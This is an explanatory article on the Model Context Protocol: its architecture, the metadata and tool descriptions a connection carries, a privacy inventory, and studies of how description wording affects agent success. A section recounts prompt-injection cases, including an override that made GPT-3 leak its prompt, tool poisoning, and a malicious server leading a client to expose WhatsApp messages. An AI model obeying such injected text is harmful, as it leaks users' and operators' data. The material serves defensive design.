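# Deciding how much context an agent-to-tool protocol should carry: usefulness against exposure

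## What passes between an AI agent and its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call outside tools. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or change a delivery address. An application gets around this by treating some of the model's output as a request, running that request in ordinary software, and adding the result to the text the model reads next. People usually call a model working in this loop an AI agent, and the functions it can request are its tools. MCP specifies the format of the messages between the application and the tools.

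David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic released it in November 2024 because every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security, call this the "M × N integration problem", because M model providers and N data sources need M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each side does the work once, so ten applications and twenty data sources need thirty implementations instead of two hundred. The Model Context Protocol *Specification* (2025) names the Language Server Protocol, a standard way for development tools to support programming languages, as an inspiration.

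Other companies adopted MCP quickly. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had set up with Block and OpenAI. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP, and Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. Monthly downloads of the development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that called MCP the de facto standard and warned that its spread had outpaced its security model.

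Besides commands, an MCP connection carries tool descriptions, details of the calling application, permissions, and identifiers for tracing a request through several systems. Some of this enters the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when it decides what to do, and some goes to the tool's operator. Whoever sets up a connection has to decide how much to let through in each direction.

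### Host, model, client and tool server

For example, a retailer's support staff might answer customers with the help of an AI assistant that connects to three tool servers. The retailer runs two of them, one for support tickets and one for the customer database. An outside delivery firm runs the third, which reports where parcels are.

The host is the assistant application. It shows the staff a chat window, stores the conversation, and controls what text the model receives. The model exchanges text with the host and never connects to a tool server directly. The host runs clients, components that each handle the connection to exactly one server, so the retailer's host has three. A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host, and it can run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how Visual Studio Code, a code editor,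 can connect both to a file server on the user's computer and to a server that the software company Sentry runs on its platform.

This arrangement reflects a principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host, and each server should receive only the contextual information it needs. So the delivery firm should not learn what is in the customer database merely because both servers connect to the same assistant. Separate clients keep the connections apart, but they don't control what the host and the model write into the messages.

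### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes in about a late parcel, and a member of staff asks the assistant where it is.

Before anyone asks a question, each client has normally sent its server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned a definition of each tool it offers. The delivery firm's server might return a tool named `track_parcel`, with a description ("Get the current location and expected delivery date of a parcel") and an input schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the tool's arguments. Here the schema would specify one text argument, the tracking number, and might include a line on where to find it.

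The host merges the definitions from all three servers into one list and gives it to the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, traced the requests that four widely used hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) send to their models. Each request has three parts: a system prompt, with standing instructions from the host's developer; the tool list, which includes the host's own built-in tools; and the conversation so far. The delivery firm's wording is therefore usually in the context even when the staff member is asking about a refund, unless the host loads definitions only as needed.

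The model compares the question with the descriptions, picks `track_parcel`, and fills in the tracking number from the conversation. (If the number is not there, it may first call a tool on the ticket server to read the customer's message.) At this point it has output only a tool name and some arguments, and nothing has happened outside the host.

The host now has to decide whether to go ahead with the call. By default, the hosts that Li and Gao studied ask the user to confirm each call, but they also offer an auto-run mode that skips this step. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call. Hosts check little besides the user's confirmation. Li and Gao found that a host would invoke a tool that no longer existed, because the model had taken its name from old conversation history. They ran each test only five times for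 every pairing of host and model, so their results show that this can happen but not how often.

Once the call goes ahead, the client for the delivery firm's server sends it a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version, the features the client supports and, usually, the client's name. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, every request has had to carry its own metadata because MCP no longer keeps sessions. As a result, any copy of a server can now answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something across calls, such as an open claim for a damaged parcel, issues an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

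The server returns, for example, the depot where the parcel is and a new delivery date. The host adds this to the conversation, and the model reads it and either writes a reply for the staff member or asks for another tool. If the server needs more information to finish, such as the delivery postcode, the client repeats the original call with that information attached. The server can also report a failure in words the model can use. In one example from the specification, the server rejects a departure date, explains that it must be in the future, and gives the current date so that the model can correct the mistake and try again.

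### A manual that the model reads while it works

Programs called one another over networks through application programming interfaces (APIs) long before MCP, and the delivery firm's ordinary API could return the same information. MCP differs in who reads the documentation and when. With an ordinary API, a developer at the retailer reads the firm's documentation in advance, learns what each request does, and writes code that sends the right one at a fixed point in the program. If the firm later rewrites its documentation, the retailer's program runs as before. An odd sentence in the documentation might puzzle the developer, but it cannot make the program do anything.

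With MCP the model reads the documentation at run time and acts on it. Gaire and colleagues describe this as a move from control flow driven by the client's code to control flow driven by the model's intent. (Their comparison also lists MCP as stateful and ordinary APIs as stateless, a contrast that the July 2026 revision removed.) The protocol's designers make use of this by advising servers that issue handles to state in the tool's description how long a handle lasts, for example that a shopping basket expires after 24 hours without activity. The model can then see this when it decides whether to create one, so a sentence that would be background in a manual for programmers can change what the agent does.

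The text can also change after the retailer has reviewed it. A server may notify clients that its list of tools has changed, and a client typically then fetches the new list. The NSA warns that a server that users have approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further approval. In that case, the model may receive the new wording before anyone has read it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025, is MCP's counterpart for conversations between agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate layer from MCP, which links an agent to its tools. Agents that use A2A deal with each other as peers on tasks that may run long. In an example from A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, a customer service agent hands a difficult billing question to a specialised billing agent. Each agent publishes an Agent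 Card, a file that describes its identity, skills and access requirements to other agents.

### Help and exposure in both directions

Text from a server can help the model or mislead it. If the delivery firm's description includes the fact that tracking numbers begin with two letters, the model is less likely to send an order number by mistake. A careless description can mislead the model. For example, if the tool is described as answering "all delivery questions", the model may call it for a question that only the ticket can answer. A hostile description can do more harm, and it arrives in the same field as an honest one. Under MCP, clients should treat a server's optional annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. This is sound advice, but it is hard for a host to apply to descriptions as a whole, because the model has to read a tool's description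 to know what the tool is for.

Data from the host can help the server do its job, but it can also reveal things about the retailer and its customers. The delivery firm needs the tracking number. With the postcode it could tell apart two parcels that a customer has confused, and the client's name and version would help its engineers find a fault. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the name and version as intended for display, logging and debugging, and the protocol does not verify them. From the same data, the firm would also learn which assistant software the retailer uses and, over many calls, how often the retailer's customers ask about their parcels and from where. The firm will have this data even though it may have no interest in it.

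The server's operator writes the input schema and the model fills it in from whatever is in the context, so the schema links what the agent receives to what it sends. If the delivery firm adds an optional field for the customer's full message, with a note that this improves accuracy, a helpful model may well copy in the whole message, including the complaint and the phone number. Even if the firm does use the text to improve its answers, the retailer will have sent an outside company more than it meant to. The principle that one server cannot see into another does not prevent this, because the model reads the customer database's output and writes the parcel server's input. The NSA's guidance describes a similar demonstration, in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to expose messages from a trusted WhatsApp server connected to the same agent.

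### Prompt injection and permissions

That demonstration is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The term comes from a September 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison. He had been using a model to turn plain English questions into database queries and saw the danger of mixing untrusted input into a prompt. In one of the post's examples, GPT-3 was given a passage to translate from English to Spanish, but the passage contained an order to ignore the instructions above, write "LOL" and then print a copy of the full prompt. The model complied, which let an outsider both steer it and extract text that its operator might have wanted to keep private.

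The weakness carries over to agents because the system prompt, the tool definitions and the results all reach the model as text, and nothing in text reliably marks which parts carry authority. Injected text can do more harm in an agent because the model can act. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when the injected text is in a tool definition, but it can also arrive in a tool's result. The retailer has every reason to trust its own ticket server, yet that server constantly delivers untrusted text because customers write the tickets. A host that records only whether it trusts a server's operator will miss whether it can trust the text that the server passes on.

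Permissions, the rules about what an agent may do, limit what an injected instruction can achieve. Ordinary software enforces them, so a persuasive sentence in the context does not change them. Some are set in the host, such as which tools may run without confirmation. Others belong to the access token, a credential that the client presents to a server. A token can carry scopes, which are named permissions, such as one to read tracking data and another to redirect parcels. How narrow the scopes are matters a great deal. In an example the NSA cites, users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, granted its tools blanket access to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

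Much of this is optional. MCP does not require every server to use authorization. According to its 2025 specification, the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so that work falls to whoever builds the host and the servers. The specification recommends that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to guard against accidental or deliberate data leaks. At the retailer, a member of staff would then notice a customer's phone number before it went to the delivery firm, unless someone had switched on auto-run.

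Permissions also affect what the model reads, because a server may vary its list of tools according to the scopes on the client's token. If the retailer's token covers tracking but not redirection, the delivery firm's server can omit the redirection tool from its list, so that tool's description never enters the context.

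## Listing every field and who can read or write it

Before the retailer can decide what its connection to the delivery firm should carry, it needs a list of what the connection already carries. For each field, the list should record who writes it, who can read it, how long it lasts, and whether the model sees it. Only text that the model sees can steer the agent, but other data can still reveal more to outsiders than they need to know.

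Field names should come from the schema, the file that defines the structure of every Model Context Protocol (MCP) message. Model Context Protocol describes the schema as the source of truth for the protocol, and papers and announcements about MCP sometimes contradict it.

### What the delivery firm writes in a tool definition

The delivery firm writes the whole definition of `track_parcel`. Model Context Protocol's schema requires only the name and the input schema.

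The name identifies the tool in a call. Names should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so the host needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. Model Context Protocol advises against taking the prefix from the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same name.

The title and icons are for the staff member's screen. If an icon is a link, the host fetches the image over the internet to display it. According to Model Context Protocol, hosts should fetch icons without credentials and check that they come from the server's own origin, because other addresses could be used for tracking.

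The description is free text, and the schema sets no maximum length. The input schema also contains free text, since each argument can have its own description. An output schema specifies the structure of the data the tool returns, so the host can check a result before passing it on.

Annotations are hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems. The firm writes these hints for its own tool, and the protocol does not check that they are true.

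The delivery firm can also put text in a tool definition's `_meta` field, which holds extra data, and in the general instructions its server can publish about itself. Both are easy to overlook. A host may add the server's instructions to the system prompt, where the firm's text could appear among the host developer's standing instructions without being in any tool definition.

### What servers publish in practice

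Most servers use only part of this. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 servers. They searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars, screened them by hand, and connected a small client to each server to record what it returned.

All 1,856 tools had a name, a description and an input schema. The paper calls all three required, although the schema makes the description optional. Optional fields were much rarer, with annotations on 325 tools, output schemas on 234, titles on 160 and icons on none. More than four in five tools had no annotations, so a host set to skip confirmation only for read-only tools would usually have no annotation to check.

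Another 322 tools had a field called `execution`, which is no longer in the schema. It declared whether a tool could run as a long background task, and the July 2026 revision moved such tasks from the core protocol to an extension, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The survey therefore describes servers built for earlier revisions.

The descriptions averaged about 55 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each often a short word or part of one. But this average combines very different descriptions. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, in roughly 15 tokens. Another 28% added constraints, such as what input the tool needs, and averaged 97 tokens. Only 7% carried security guidance, such as restrictions on use or limits on access, and these averaged 264 tokens. (Shi and colleagues went on to build a defence that writes such guidance into descriptions.)

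Most of the descriptive text is in the input schemas. Argument descriptions averaged about 100 tokens per tool, so a retailer that reviewed only each tool's `description` field would miss nearly two thirds of the text. The servers offered 18 or 19 tools each on average, or roughly 2,900 tokens of descriptions per server. Three such servers would add almost 9,000 tokens to the context before anyone asked a question.

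These figures come from popular open-source projects, and Shi and colleagues left out servers that generate their tool definitions at run time, so a company's internal servers could look quite different. A retailer can still compare its own list with the survey. If the delivery firm's description of a single tracking tool ran to 800 tokens, for example, it would be worth finding out why.

### The same call before and after July 2026

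Suppose the assistant had called `track_parcel` in June 2026, under the 25 November 2025 revision. The client first had to open the connection with a handshake, sending an `initialize` request that contained the protocol version, the client's name and version, and its capabilities (the optional features it supports). The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then sent in a header of every later request. The call itself could then contain little more than the tool's name and the tracking number. The handshake was mandatory, but the Agentic AI Foundation points out that each server's developer chose whether to assign session identifiers and store data about each client.

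Under the 28 July 2026 revision, the client can send the call immediately, because every request now carries the data that the two sides used to exchange once, when they connected.

| Data | Revision of November 2025 | Revision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version | In the handshake, then in a header | In the body and a header of every request |
| Client name and version | Once, in the handshake | In every request, unless someone has configured the client to omit them |
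| Client capabilities | Once, in the handshake | In every request |
| Log level | In a separate request | In each request for which the client wants log messages |
| Session identifier | In a header of every request, if the server issued one | None |
| Tool name | In the body of the call | In the body and a header of the call |
| Arguments | In the body of the call | In the body, and some also in headers if the server asks for this |
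| Reference to stored state | Often the session identifier | A handle, which the model passes as an argument |

The client puts most of this in `_meta`, which holds non-argument data in each request. It must include the protocol version (`protocolVersion`) and the client's capabilities (`clientCapabilities`), and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The client's name and version (`clientInfo`) are recommended but not required.

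The maintainers' own examples are incomplete. Model Context Protocol (2026), the May announcement of the release candidate, shows a call whose `_meta` contains only the client's name and version, and Model Context Protocol's July release post repeats it. A server that followed the specification would have to reject that call. Google's article about the release has a complete example.

Besides a name and version, the client information can include a website address and a description, which might cover what the client is for. If the retailer's host set the description to "assistant for customer complaints", the delivery firm would receive that phrase with every parcel it looked up. The capabilities are less revealing. They can be an empty object, or they can list what the host supports, such as showing the user a form on the server's behalf.

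Two other kinds of metadata are optional. The client can use the log level (`logLevel`), which the maintainers have deprecated, to ask the server for log messages of at least a given severity. Without it, the server must not send any. Trace identifiers come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, and use the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Engineers can use `traceparent` to follow one parcel enquiry from the assistant through the client to the delivery firm's server and the systems behind it. The other two carry additional values. `baggage` can hold anything the application's developers attach, so the retailer should check actual requests to see what it contains.

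Some data also appear in HTTP headers, which precede the body of a web request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the headers `Mcp-Method`, which is `tools/call` for the parcel enquiry, and `Mcp-Name`, which is `track_parcel`. The server must reject a request whose headers and body do not match. Load balancers and other equipment along the way can use these headers to direct or limit traffic without parsing the body, and can also record them.

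The server's developer can have arguments copied into headers too. If the input schema marks an argument `x-mcp-header`, a client that follows the specification copies its value into a header whose name begins with `Mcp-Param-`. The delivery firm might mark the postcode so that its network could send each enquiry to the right regional data centre, and every customer's postcode would then appear in a header. Developers are advised, but not required, to leave passwords and personal data unmarked, so the retailer should search each input schema for this mark. Clients use Base64 to encode values that contain unusual characters, but anyone can decode it, so the encoding does not make those values more private.

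### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Their main reason was that sessions make a service harder to scale. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and a session ties its client to the copy that started the session, unless all the copies share a store of session data. Google's engineers, who say they led the change, had run into this limit when they deployed MCP servers across the company's cloud.

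Another reason Model Context Protocol gave for its proposal to drop the handshake was that it combined separate functions, so a client could not state its capabilities without also starting a connection that both sides had to manage. Its case for the new headers was also practical. Without them, it explained, a load balancer had to decrypt and parse the whole body of a request to find out which tool the request was for.

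Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed replacing hidden session state with handles, which are identifiers for stored state that the model itself carries from one call to the next. The maintainers report from experience, without measurements, that handles are often more powerful than session state because the model can combine handles from different tools and reason about them.

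The Agentic AI Foundation makes a stronger case with an example about reliability, in which one tool sets the current environment and later calls use it without naming it. If two calls set different environments, or the client repeats one of those calls after a timeout, the result of a later call depends on which setting came last. If each call instead passes the environment as an argument, that order no longer matters, and a person reviewing the call can see what it will affect.

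None of these arguments is about confidentiality, which the change weakens. Under the old design, a log entry for one parcel enquiry might show only a session identifier and a tracking number. The same entry now usually identifies the assistant software and its version as well. Handles used to be in connection data that the model never read. They are now in the model's context, where text from other servers can influence what the model does with them.

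### State that travels with the call

If the delivery firm lets staff open a claim for a damaged parcel, its `create_claim` tool might return the handle `clm_7f3a9`. The protocol has no special field for handles, so the retailer can't find them by searching for field names, and someone has to read the tool results. The handle works for as long as the firm keeps the claim, even across different connections.

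If the server needs a postcode before it can open the claim, it can also return its unfinished work in a string called `requestState`, which the client holds and sends back with the postcode. The model doesn't need to see this string, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the client to return it unchanged without inspecting it.

But that does not make the contents secret. The sample string in the May announcement is plain Base64 and decodes to a step number and a list of three files. A server must protect the string against tampering if it affects access or business decisions, and should include the user's identity, an expiry time and a digest of the original request. A signature meets the tampering requirement but doesn't hide the contents. If the firm signs the string without encrypting it, anyone with access to the retailer's own logs might be able to decode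 staff identities from them.

Lists of tools come with two fields that govern how clients may cache them. `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh. `cacheScope` is either "public", which lets any client or shared cache store the list and serve it to anyone, or "private", which limits reuse to requests with the same authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires both fields on lists of tools, prompts and resources, on the contents of resources, and on the server's description of itself. Results of tool calls do not carry them.

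### An inventory for the support assistant

The table covers the connection to the delivery firm ("the firm") under the July 2026 revision. "Gateways" are load balancers, proxies and similar equipment that handle a request in transit. The table lists them only for header fields, although gateways that decrypt the traffic can also read the body.

The last column assumes that the host gives the model tool definitions, results and error messages but not request metadata. The protocol does not guarantee this, so the retailer should record the requests that its own host sends to the model, as Li and Gao did with four hosts. Unless the retailer runs the model itself, everything sent to the model also goes to the company that runs it.

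| Field | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Firm | Host, staff, gateways | Until the host fetches a new list; longer in old conversations | Yes |
| Title | Firm | Host, staff | Until the host fetches a new list | Usually not |
| Icons | Firm | Host, staff | Until the host fetches a new list | No |
| Description | Firm | Host; staff if the host shows it | Until the host fetches a new list | Yes |
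| Input schema | Firm | Host; staff if the host shows it | Until the host fetches a new list | Yes |
| Output schema | Firm | Host | Until the host fetches a new list | Depends on the host |
| Annotations | Firm | Host | Until the host fetches a new list | Depends on the host |
| Server's instructions | Firm | Host | Until the host fetches them again | Depends on the host |
| Arguments | Model | Host, staff, firm | As long as the conversation and the firm's records | Yes |
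| `Mcp-Param-` headers | Client, from the arguments | Firm, gateways | One request, plus logs | Only as arguments |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Client | Firm, gateways | One request, plus logs | Only the tool name |
| Protocol version | Client | Firm, gateways | One request, plus logs | No |
| Client name and version | Client | Firm | One request, plus logs | No |
| Client capabilities | Client | Firm | One request, plus logs | No |
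| Log level | Client | Firm | One request, plus logs | No |
| Trace identifiers | Host's monitoring software | Firm, services behind it, monitoring systems | As long as anyone keeps the trace | No |
| Access token | Authorization server | Client, firm, gateways | Until it expires or someone revokes it | No |
| Answers to a request for more input | Staff or host | Host, firm | One request, plus the firm's records | Depends on the host |
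| `requestState` | Firm | Client, firm | Until the retry, plus logs | No |
| Result | Firm | Host, staff | As long as the conversation | Yes |
| Handle | Firm; the model copies it | Host, staff, firm | As long as the firm keeps the state | Yes |
| `ttlMs`, `cacheScope` | Firm | Client, shared caches | Until the client discards the stored list | No |
| Error message | Firm | Host; staff if the host shows it | As long as the conversation | Usually |

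The retailer needs a separate table for each server. In the ticket server's table, for example, the row for results would list customers as writers, because they write the text of the tickets.

### What inventories usually miss

Error messages are easy to forget because they appear only when something goes wrong. A tool's own failures come back inside its result, where the model can read them. Errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, are returned separately, and the host may pass those on to the model too. These request errors have a `data` field that can contain anything, including errors from other software. If the delivery firm's database rejected a query, the full error could end up in the retailer's context. To fill in this row, the retailer has to cause some failures on purpose, such as by sending a tracking number that doesn't exist.

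Logs keep copies of fields that should have lasted for only one request. Clients should log tool use for audit, and those logs may well contain customer details that the model put into the arguments. The maintainers suggest that servers replace the old logging feature with OpenTelemetry or, for local servers, standard error. Log data would then leave through channels that a list of MCP fields does not cover.

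Caches can give a list more readers than its author expected. If the delivery firm marks its tool list "public", a shared cache may serve it to the firm's other customers, even though the retailer had to log in to get it. A mistake is most likely when the list differs between customers, for example because one has a custom tool. The official Python development kit avoids this by marking every result private with a `ttlMs` of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Even a "private" result can be shared by everyone who uses the same authorization, such as a support team with one access token.

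An inventory also goes out of date when a server changes its tools, and an administrator may see a different list from the support staff if their tokens have different scopes. A client gets change notifications only if the server sends them and the client has subscribed. Otherwise it relies on `ttlMs`, which is only a hint, and it may keep using an old list if it can't fetch a new one. The retailer should store a full copy of each list with the date and the token's scopes, and compare it with every new list.

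A server may still accept requests in the old format. By default, servers built with Model Context Protocol's new development kit for the TypeScript programming language answer clients of both the 2025 and 2026 revisions at the same address. If one team's assistant has the new client and another's has the old one, the delivery firm will receive different fields from each, and the inventory has to cover both.

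## Measuring what extra context does for the agent

The inventory lists what the delivery firm's tool definitions contain, but having all of it may not make the assistant work better. To find out, the retailer can give the assistant the same tasks before and after changing one part of the definitions, then compare the results. Researchers call this test an ablation when the change removes something.

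### Comparing two versions of a definition

The retailer needs tasks whose answers it can check. Old support tickets are a good source, because staff have already resolved them. The tasks should include questions that need `track_parcel`, questions that need another tool, and questions that need no tool, since a description can make the model call a tool too often or too rarely.

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether it helps to tell the model that tracking numbers begin with two letters. It runs every task twice, once with this fact in the tool description and once without it. The model, the system prompt, the other tools and the host's limits stay the same. The retailer doesn't need the delivery firm's help, because its own client can replace the description before the model reads it.

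It then compares the task success rate, average steps per task and number of tokens. Because the tool list is normally part of every request to the model, a 20-token sentence in that list adds 200 tokens over a conversation with ten requests.

The evaluation should compare outcomes task by task. Let *b* be the number of tasks that the assistant completes only with the sentence, and *c* the number that it completes only without it. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, computes (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). If the sentence made no difference, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

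The same method works for a whole server. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 25 software troubleshooting tasks with three MCP tools, with one, and with none.

Removing a field to see whether the model picks a different tool doesn't work for every field in the inventory. Leaving out the client's name, for example, can't affect which tool the model picks, so the retailer would have to ask the delivery firm's engineers how much they use the name. For a postcode, the retailer can check whether the firm's answers get worse without it.

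### A stock-price tool that fetched years of data

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of a small change in wording with a scenario in which a financial company connects an assistant to a popular server for Yahoo Finance, a source of market data. The server's `get_historical_stock_prices` tool takes a `period` argument. Its description tells the model to use either `period` or "start and end", but doesn't name the start and end dates as arguments or give their format.

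The assistant works well when users ask for the last month of prices. But when someone asks what happened around last March, the model can't determine how to request a range of dates, so it uses `period` to fetch several years of prices, which slows responses and raises costs.

The company switches to a copy of the server whose description names `start_date` and `end_date` and specifies the format `yyyy-mm-dd`. The model now requests only the dates it needs.

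A test that counted only correct answers might have missed this problem, because the excess data included the right prices. The token count would have revealed it. Hasan and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, without measurements, but they then tested descriptions on a larger scale.

### Defects in 856 tool descriptions

They collected the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers, of which organisations such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 and the open-source community the rest. From Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, they identified six components of a good description:

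- Purpose: what the tool does.
- Guidelines: when to use the tool, and how.
- Limitations: where the tool fails or works less well.
- Parameter explanation: what each argument means, beyond its data type.
- Length and completeness: at least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool.
- Examples: sample uses of the tool.

Three models scored each component of a description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell". By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. Nearly 90% did not state the tool's limitations, about as many lacked guidelines, and 56% had an unclear purpose. Official servers did no better than community ones; PayPal's entire description of one tool, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

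These figures measure how far descriptions depart from common advice, not how often the descriptions cause mistakes. A tool with an obvious name and one argument could work well even if its description gives no limitations or examples.

### What fuller descriptions changed

Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions, adding real examples and failures that the researchers had collected by running the tools. They then measured the effect with MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six domains, including finance and web search, in which programs check the outcome of each task.

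| Model | Success, original | Success, fuller | Steps, original | Steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. The agents also passed more of the individual checks within each task, even on tasks they did not complete.

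The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both the original and the fuller descriptions. For the other three models, they took the results for the original descriptions from an earlier paper, because running the whole benchmark once on one model costs between $75 and $600. Qwen3-Next completed 49 tasks with the fuller descriptions and 36 with the originals, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), and it took about a quarter fewer steps with the fuller ones. The reported rise in steps therefore comes entirely from comparisons with another team's runs.

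Qwen3-Next also received shorter rewritten descriptions than the other models, because its context window is small. They covered only purpose, guidelines and limitations. The shorter text may be why it took fewer steps, but the experiment can't separate that from the difference in how the researchers obtained the baselines.

Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). In three of these, the drop was a single task. Qwen3-Coder, for example, went from five to four of the 19 3D design tasks. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from 15 to 10 of the 55 web search tasks, but the new runs used a different search server. So the study gives fairly weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm. Its clearest result is in finance, the domain with the stock-price tool, where all four models improved by 15 to 32.5 points.

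### Which parts of a description helped

Hasan and colleagues then removed components from the fuller descriptions in five combinations of domain and model. The table shows the share of tasks completed. Length has no row because it depends on the other five components.

| Components kept | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
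|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All but examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose, guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose, limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose, examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose, parameter explanation | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

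No combination of description components was best in every domain. In finance, a description with only the purpose and guidelines did better than the full one. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool stops at the previous day's closing price. The limitations, written by GPT-4.1 mini, included a vague remark about a contradiction that the model should resolve first. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this kind of text dilutes useful instructions.

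The shorter descriptions did about as well as the full ones. Across the 192 tasks in the five columns, the agent succeeded on 57 with the full descriptions and 61 with the best shorter ones. The outcomes differed on 26 tasks, with 15 successes for the shorter descriptions and 11 for the full ones. McNemar's formula gives 16/26, or about 0.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The comparison is also biased toward the shorter descriptions, because the researchers picked the best of several after seeing the results.

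Removing only the examples also made no statistically significant difference, but each column has only 19 to 55 tasks, and a test that small can detect only large effects. On web search, successes fell from ten to seven without the examples, which could be chance or a real loss. If the retailer wants to shorten a description, it could reasonably try removing the examples first, as long as it tests the result on its own tasks.

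### How wording decides between equivalent tools

A tool's description also affects whether the model picks it over others that do the same job. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and sorted the problems in their descriptions into 18 types under four headings: accuracy, functionality (what the tool does and when to use it), completeness and conciseness. The most common problem was a repeated tool name, in 7,894 cases. In 3,449 cases the description got a parameter wrong, and in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns.

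They then tested each of the four qualities separately. For ten kinds of server, they generated versions that ran the same code but differed in how well their descriptions met one standard. GPT-4o mini chose between them for 1,000 requests, from a bare "Read file" to a detailed request with a full file path. Each tool had a random identifier as its name, so the model had to rely on the description.

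Functionality mattered most to the model's choice of tools. The model chose tools that did well on functionality 17.8% of the time and tools that did badly 6.2% of the time, a gap of 11.6 points. The gap was 8.8 points for accuracy, 5.9 for completeness and only 1.5 for conciseness. Functionality mattered more for vague requests, and completeness mattered more for detailed ones.

In another test, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The researchers kept the rewritten descriptions close to their original length, so the model was probably not just choosing the longest one.

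The 20% baseline is only what chance would predict. A better comparison would be how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, since it may already have chosen some servers more often than others. Wang and colleagues also tested only one small model, and they measured which tool it chose but not whether that tool then completed the request.

This gain goes mainly to the operator of the chosen server. If two delivery firms offered equivalent tracking tools, better wording could win one of them most of the retailer's enquiries without making any answer more accurate. The retailer should therefore count a higher selection rate as a benefit only if the task success rate also rises. An operator could also exploit the effect deliberately, which makes it a security question.

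### Why more context can make an agent worse

Many tools have similar names and purposes, so adding servers soon gives the model several plausible choices. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers, counted 32 that offered a tool named `search`. Other servers' tools had names such as `web_search`, `websearch` and `search_web`. The survey also cites OpenAI's advice that developers offer a model fewer than 20 functions at a time.

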